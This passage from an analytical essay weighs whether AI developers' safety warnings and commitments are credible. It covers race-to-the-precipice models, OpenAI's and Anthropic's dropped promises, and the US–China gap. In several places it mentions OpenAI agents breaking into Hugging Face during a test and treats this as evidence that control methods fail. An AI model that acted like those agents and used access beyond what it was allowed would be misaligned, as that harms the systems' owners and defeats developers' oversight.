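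AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly all of this, including the slow spread of AI, the speed limits and the claim that control is enough. The project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply, argued that evolution never selected people for skills such as forecasting, so there is no reason to think human ability is near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point because they were comparing AI with trained teams using computers, not with people's evolved abilities alone.

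### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view easier to test by naming two tasks in which they thought AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that good human teams are already close to the limit. The claim about persuasion is hard to test, because few ethics boards would approve an experiment in persuading people to harm themselves.

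The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now close in skill. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged them too close to tell apart, and reported that forecasters gave an AI system a 15 per cent chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places. But luck plays a large part in a single tournament. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson found a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in spring 2025.

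The prediction therefore holds for now, though it would fail if the bots pulled well ahead of human teams over the next year or two. How much more accurate forecasts can become is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares skilled forecasters with someone who guesses 50 per cent every time, using the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of probability forecasts. Skill improves the score by only 0.04 in sports, but professionals improve it by 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. The professionals have removed much more uncertainty than anyone can in sports, but the scores don't show how much of the rest is chance. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, and doubts that forecasting is an important test of the whole theory.

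Other parts of the theory have held up less well. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but a year later OpenAI was concentrating its research on it. They also took a shift towards useful products as a sign that companies were giving up on the idea that AGI would remove every obstacle, and OpenAI's research priorities don't fit that reading well. AI has since solved many famous open problems in mathematics, although their theory always allowed for a few fields, like chess, in which machines would far surpass people. The Hugging Face break-in also casts doubt on the claim that control is easy. Even if Higgins is right that OpenAI had simply restricted its agents badly, one of the world's richest developers failed at the method that was supposed to be enough.

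The claim about slow spread has held up better, mainly because it covers decades and little of that time has passed. A proof can be completed on a computer, but a drug still has to go through trials and reach patients.

Narayanan now gives the theory's main exception more prominence. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework applied even to self-improving AI, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. In his July conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes this possibility seriously but says he is not losing sleep over it, because nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he was a guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*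 (2026). The episode's title contradicts the idea that intelligence is power, from which Yudkowsky and Bostrom derived both the benefit and the danger.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics on the free-market right are as suspicious of the companies' warnings as Hao is, but they want the government to do less. They accuse developers of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. In 2023 Andreessen borrowed an analogy from the economist Bruce Yandle, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of principle and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. Andreessen compared sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists and company leaders who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

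Such a strategy could work because many costs of regulation are fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40 per cent for a startup that takes in $50 million.

Some of the developers' behaviour fits this view. In May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes how he and Amodei supported a slower pace in September 2026, while Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, objected. But Musk also supported it, and his company was not leading. Altman had also told the Senate in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, which would be odd if he wanted licensing to protect his company.

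The content of the rules is better evidence about regulatory capture than the list of people who ask for them. Capture should produce laws that burden small companies more than large ones. California's SB 53, one of the laws Amodei recommends as a model, does the reverse, because its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. His newer proposal for speed limits deserves more suspicion, because if everyone had to advance at the same reduced rate, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. A limit that restrained only the most capable models would let rivals catch up, and it would be hard to accuse a leading developer of capture for supporting one.

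### A useful belief can be true

A company that sells flood barriers profits from flood warnings, but its profits have no effect on the river. In the same way, a developer's interest in a belief about superintelligence does not make the belief false. It affects how much outsiders should rely on the developer's word, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).

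Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the danger, or odds of 1 to 9. If developers are equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, their warning should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. If they are twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Suspicion of the developers can justify giving their warning no weight, but the estimate should fall below 10 per cent only if they are more likely to warn when there is no danger.

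Companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger, as the tobacco industry did with cancer. AI companies don't, which is some evidence that their argument isn't self-serving. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a product that could end the world must also be very powerful, so warning about it can make it more impressive, whereas the link to cancer did not make cigarettes more impressive.

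The timing of the warnings helps the developers' case more. Legg and Altman wrote down their fears before they had AI companies, and Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Owning those companies can't have caused their fears, but it could still affect how they get from believing that superintelligence is dangerous to believing that they are the right people to build it. Beliefs about AI can also give people a financial motive. Narayanan observes that anyone who expects AI to replace all human work within a few years has a reason to get rich first, and says that many people in Silicon Valley have chosen to do so.

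Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Its delay in releasing Claude in 2022 is the most persuasive example, because the company was little known and lost the chance to introduce the public to this kind of chatbot before ChatGPT did. Amodei has also said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That refusal also hurt some of its competitors, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives. Altman likewise accepts that safety measures have "significant costs" and says that a slower pace is well worth them, but he gives up nothing by saying this.

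Amodei's theory of a race to the top makes his reply harder to judge. If responsible practices do attract recruits and customers, a company that cared only about money would adopt many of them too. Outsiders could distinguish it from a sincere company only when a precaution was expensive and won no admiration.

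## Whether a careful entrant makes the race safer

A developer can be sincere about safety and still make the world more dangerous by joining the race. Amodei believes Anthropic has made the world safer by joining, and that careful building could bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. Testing this requires comparing the current race with one without Anthropic, taking into account how Anthropic affects its rivals. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and the companies' history.

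### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI and Society* in 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, whatever precautions the other teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

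A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 2, it helps half as much.

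Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, the AI becomes more dangerous by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

ε × s × e ÷ µ = ε ÷ 2, so s = µ ÷ 2e.

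With n teams, each wins one time in n, and s becomes µ ÷ ne, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas for this case and for better-informed teams give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
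| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If µ is 2, enmity is 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, two teams take full precautions, but adding a third raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent. Each team is now less likely to win, so it loses less by being careless. Extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

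In the model, less enmity always makes the race safer. This is awkward for companies whose founders entered because they distrusted the leader, since such distrust counts as enmity. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest that teams build trust or merge into joint projects. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and assist a careful rival would have had a similar effect.

The model's most surprising result is that the danger increases when all teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 settles on a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A strong entrant that arrives just behind the leader therefore leaves it little room for caution.

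The teams in this model differ only in capability, and all of them would trade away safety on the same terms. Under the scoring rule, a team that always took full precautions against a single rival that took none would win only if its capability exceeded the rival's by more than 1. That happens in one race out of eight when µ is 2, and never when µ is 1.

### Do rivals respond to caution?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whoever has the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Under their formula, a lead of 0.5 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 2, and more than 99 per cent when it is 10.

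States that learn each other's capabilities may cut corners on safety if they find they are nearly level, but they have little reason to if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead is enough to win everything. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. A careful company that publishes what its models can do may therefore make the race safer, unless the race is highly decisive.

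Amodei's theory depends most on rivals becoming more careful when one company does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the theory some support. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more firms mean more speed and more danger. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work. The researchers also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed.

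That support applies to a commitment that rivals believe. A private company that needs revenue to pay for its next model will find it hard to make such a commitment. A government project would not have the same need for revenue.

The economist Li Gan is less encouraging about unilateral restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI systems go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. In the model, each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan assumes that three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model then puts the risk at 53 per cent for two companies and 81 per cent for four or five.

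If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule binding all three would achieve. On these figures, an extremely cautious third company makes the race much safer than a reckless one would, but no safer than a race between only two companies, where the risk is 53 per cent. The difference between 53 and 57 is too small to rely on, partly because it depends on how Gan divides the danger among the companies.

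He also finds that rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the winner's prize is large enough compared with what every surviving company keeps, and otherwise they speed up. The prize has to be more than three times as large with three companies, and more than eight times as large with four.

A careful company might also hope to slow its rivals by convincing them that the danger is great. This can work in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms earn profits during the race, can pause at any time and can respond to each other. If the shared danger is high enough, racing stops being an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) instead assumes that coming second is worth nothing and that a disaster would hurt winner and loser alike. The size of the disaster then cancels out of each competitor's decision, so a greater danger does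 not deter anyone. AI companies in 2026 look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because several of them earn large revenues without being first. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance may be closer to Tan's competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence from real people. Volunteers played a race of at least five rounds in which unsafe choices increased their own risk of a setback. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain those choices. They also responded to what their opponents did and feared falling behind. A new competitor would give every incumbent one more company to fall behind. However, the experiment is a poor model of catastrophe, because a setback hurt only one player and a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

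### The entrant's break-even chance

The central trade-off needs only four numbers. Suppose that existing developers would build superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A more careful company enters, and the added pressure raises their risk to 23 per cent. The entrant's own risk is 10 per cent, and its chance of being first is p. If only the winner's system matters, entry makes the world safer when

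10p + 23(1 − p) < 20,

which is true if p is greater than 3/13, or about 23 per cent. One of three equally placed companies would pass this test, but one of five would narrowly fail it. The numbers are invented, and modest changes to them alter the answer a great deal:

| Rivals' risk after entry | Entrant's own risk | Chance of being first needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 10% | 23% |
| 26% | 10% | 38% |
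| 23% | 15% | 38% |
| 21% | 10% | 9% |
| 19% | 10% | None |

In the last row, the entrant's influence on rivals outweighs the pressure it puts on them, so it makes the world safer even if it never wins. Amodei's argument for a race to the top requires something like this, because the aim of that race is not to win. He expects rivals to adopt Anthropic's practices and its published safety methods, so his case depends on how the company has changed its rivals' risk.

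The calculation favours the entrant because it assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If any developer could cause one, and their chances of doing so were independent, the total risk after entry would be 1 − 0.77 × 0.90, or about 31 per cent. The entrant would then have to cut its rivals' risk from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent to keep the total risk at 20 per cent. A developer does not have to win the race to cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Emery-Xu and his colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has a larger effect on safety.

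*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives researchers less time to work with systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones arrive. If an entrant brings superintelligence forward by a year, both the rivals' 23 per cent and the entrant's 10 per cent should include the effect of the safety research lost in that year.

### DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic

DeepMind's founders had no serious rival when they started in 2010. OpenAI's founders entered the field in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021, each group partly because it distrusted an existing developer. None of the earlier companies withdrew when a new one appeared, so by 2021 three developers were competing.

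Fear of a rival can start a race even if the rival is less of a threat than it seemed. Albert Einstein had urged the American government to look into atomic weapons, but in 1947 he said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail, a remark quoted by Emery-Xu and his colleagues. OpenAI's founders had little evidence that Hassabis would misuse AGI, and their project gave him the competitor he had lacked.

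The clearest sign of acceleration is the response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and Google had shown a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 without making it generally available. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, a secondary compilation, reports that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT and released its own chatbot, Bard, within about three months. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Google already had the technology and had chosen to wait, so OpenAI's entry almost certainly led it to release a chatbot sooner.

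It is harder to say whether ChatGPT also brought forward the underlying capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, finds that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. By this measure, the faster pace began with reasoning models, almost two years after ChatGPT. OpenAI released the first of them, so this acceleration also began at a company founded to be careful. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later, which suggests that others were close to the idea or could copy it quickly. The money that ChatGPT attracted to the whole industry must also have helped, though nobody can say by how much.

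Anthropic's early record is better than OpenAI's on this count. Anthropic avoided adding to the competitive pressure in 2022 by holding Claude back, but OpenAI started the rush to release chatbots a few months later. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed rival models on most common tests, and from then on it was plainly adding to the pressure on other developers.

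By 2026 the pressure was visible inside OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in. The article also covered GPT-6 Astra, which had come out days before.

The world would not necessarily have been safer with DeepMind alone. Google might have moved faster once it saw how much money chatbots could make, or a company with no interest in safety might have taken OpenAI's place. Computers were getting cheaper and the transformer was public, so someone would probably have built powerful AI anyway. The newcomers most likely brought it forward by only some months or a few years, though even that could be harmful if safety research needed the time.

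### What other companies copied

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, published policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set. By early 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had published frameworks or drafts.

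The idea spread from one company to most of the industry in about 18 months, including companies whose leaders had shown little interest in catastrophic risk. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but it had help. The evaluators who later became METR had developed much of the concept. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the governments of Britain and South Korea secured the Seoul promises. Evaluators and governments might have achieved something similar without a new company training frontier models. But a policy was probably easier to ask for once a working competitor had adopted it, since no rival could then call it impractical.

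A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators in September 2026, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

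Rivals have copied documents and audits much more readily than delays. That matters less if the practices they copy greatly improve safety, and Gan's model gives a rough idea of how large the improvement would have to be. If all three companies raised the share of computing power they devote to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though they would race faster in response. With only two companies, each devoting 5 per cent, the risk is 53 per cent. A third company would therefore have to get the whole industry to increase its safety share fivefold to offset the risk it adds by entering. The spread of frameworks since 2023 does not show a change of that size.

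Shared safety research has a mixed record too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. It became a standard method for making language models more helpful and less harmful. It also helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that millions of people tried it, so joint safety research by two rivals helped set off the race between them. More recent work has less commercial value. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results. Such cooperation is easier to count as a pure gain, and it requires at least two companies with frontier models.

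### The American lead over China

Developers who say that abstaining would only change who builds superintelligence often have China in mind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months and mentions export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

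Other reports measure the gap in percentages, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford's annual AI Index in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. These figures may not come from the same tests, so they don't establish that the gap widened in June and then narrowed again. A difference of a few per cent in a score can also represent many months of work.

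Even estimates in months depend on the method. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones since January 2026, but at the rate of 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months.

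Chinese developers were probably four to nine months behind in late 2026. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the American lead "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers, so the withdrawal of any one Chinese company would not change much either.

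So the claim about abstention is well supported for a single American company. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and Chinese developers would surpass Anthropic's current models within about a year.

The claim would be weaker if every American company stopped. The seven-month gap measures how quickly Chinese developers follow a path that Americans have already shown to work, and they do this partly by training on American models' answers. Without an American frontier to follow, and with fewer advanced chips, they might take much longer to reach superintelligence than the gap suggests. They would probably still get there if nobody stopped them, so an American halt alone would delay superintelligence by an uncertain amount. The gap is not evidence about what would happen if both countries stopped.

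It is also unclear whether a larger American lead would make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and his colleagues report a related result from earlier work, that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

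China's position in 2026 can't justify the founders' original decisions to enter the race. In 2015 OpenAI's founders were worried about DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, and in 2021 Anthropic's founders were worried about OpenAI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not exist until 2023.

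## Whether developers have kept their commitments under commercial pressure

A developer's record on earlier promises is the best guide to whether it will keep a promise to build superintelligence carefully. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept many of their promises to test models and publish the results, but they have dropped or weakened most of the promises that would have limited their profits or required them to stop.

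### How much money is at stake

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that lenders can exchange for shares.

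Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing. Its third-quarter revenue was about 47 per cent higher than the previous quarter's. If that growth continued and depended entirely on new models, a six-week pause would leave revenue 16 per cent below trend, a loss of about $4 billion in a quarter that would otherwise bring in $25 billion. The actual loss would be smaller because existing models would keep attracting customers during the pause. Still, a promise to pause, which cost Anthropic very little when it made one in 2023, could now cost it billions.

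OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The total included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. OpenAI was then preparing to go public in the last quarter of the year, but decided not to in 2026. It therefore doesn't have to publish accounts like Anthropic's, so outsiders know less about the pressure it is under.

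### OpenAI's cap on profits

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company in history, since an ordinary success would not reach it.

OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. In a letter to staff that May, Altman had written that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. OpenAI's founders had wanted more than one such project, and the competition they helped create became a reason to drop a promise to the public.

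OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end its nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. No official with similar power to challenge the plan insisted that OpenAI keep its cap on investors' returns.

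### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

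The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of only the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. By OpenAI's own figures, that capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while devoting about 2 per cent of its 2025 capacity to a problem it called one of the most important of the time.

### OpenAI's mission and Musk's lawsuit

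In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, the mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Critics noticed that "safely" was missing, but this is weak evidence of a new attitude to safety because the new wording is nearly the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter. The loss of the phrase about financial return matters more, because the phrase had been in the founding announcement and OpenAI removed it at about the time it gave its investors ordinary shares.

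OpenAI has never acted on the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. Altman left the promise out of his 2026 principles, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

A court dismissed Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its original purpose, the most prominent legal threat to the company's new structure, without ruling on whether OpenAI had kept its promises. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors in Oakland found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous finding and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The judge thought an appeal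 would be difficult because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact.

### Anthropic and the frontier

The dispute about Anthropic's earliest assurance is hard to settle because the company seems to have given it only in conversation. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer known as Gwern says he got the same impression from a long talk with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would train leading models for research but release only second-best ones, to avoid giving its rivals a reason to hurry. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment.

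Anthropic's written position was weaker. It gave its wish not "to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" as a reason for keeping research unpublished, but that statement did not cover which models it would release. In 2024 it claimed the lead with Claude 3 Opus. Either Anthropic had the earlier policy and dropped it without saying so, or it never had the policy and at least one investor put money into the company under a misunderstanding that its leaders could have corrected.

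### The promise to pause

Anthropic wrote down its promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) presented the policy as a public commitment to a concrete framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3, for example, is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the framework.

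The promise remained in the next few versions, though Anthropic loosened other requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, which Anthropic explained by saying that the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their tests. The policy added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

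In 2023, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it abandoned the promise to define the next level in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Shortly before that, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take it on trust when it relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

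In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole scaling policy and removed the unilateral promise to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security strong enough to withstand nearly all state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and publish reports on the risks.

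Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

1. It is clearly ahead, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

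Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that people worried about a race to the bottom fear most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

The definition of "highly capable" also matters. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not meet the second test if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the test is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But AI could then take over much of the research without triggering either promise.

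### Was the promise broken?

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial might help, but more powerful models are available by the time one ends. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the higher-level safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

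Anthropic made the promise in 2023 hoping that rivals and governments would follow, and withdrew it when they did not follow far enough. Its main argument is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development, but that was just as true when it made the promise. Anthropic does deserve some credit for not claiming to keep the promise while defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them.

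Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke a commitment by removing its promise to stop. Strictly speaking, Anthropic revised the promise before it had to act on it. The company had always been able to amend the policy, and the 2024 version allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without similar safeguards. But one critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that people should hold it to that. A promise to stop is useful to governments and rivals only if they expect the company to keep it when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic removed the promise because that point was approaching. The company writes that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and falling behind, but that such a choice "looks likely enough that we want to prepare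 for it".

The new policy is stricter about reporting. Anthropic must publish detailed risk reports, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. However, the July revision requires complete risk reports to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic also sets itself public goals that it does not treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its own safeguards against biological weapons.

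### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

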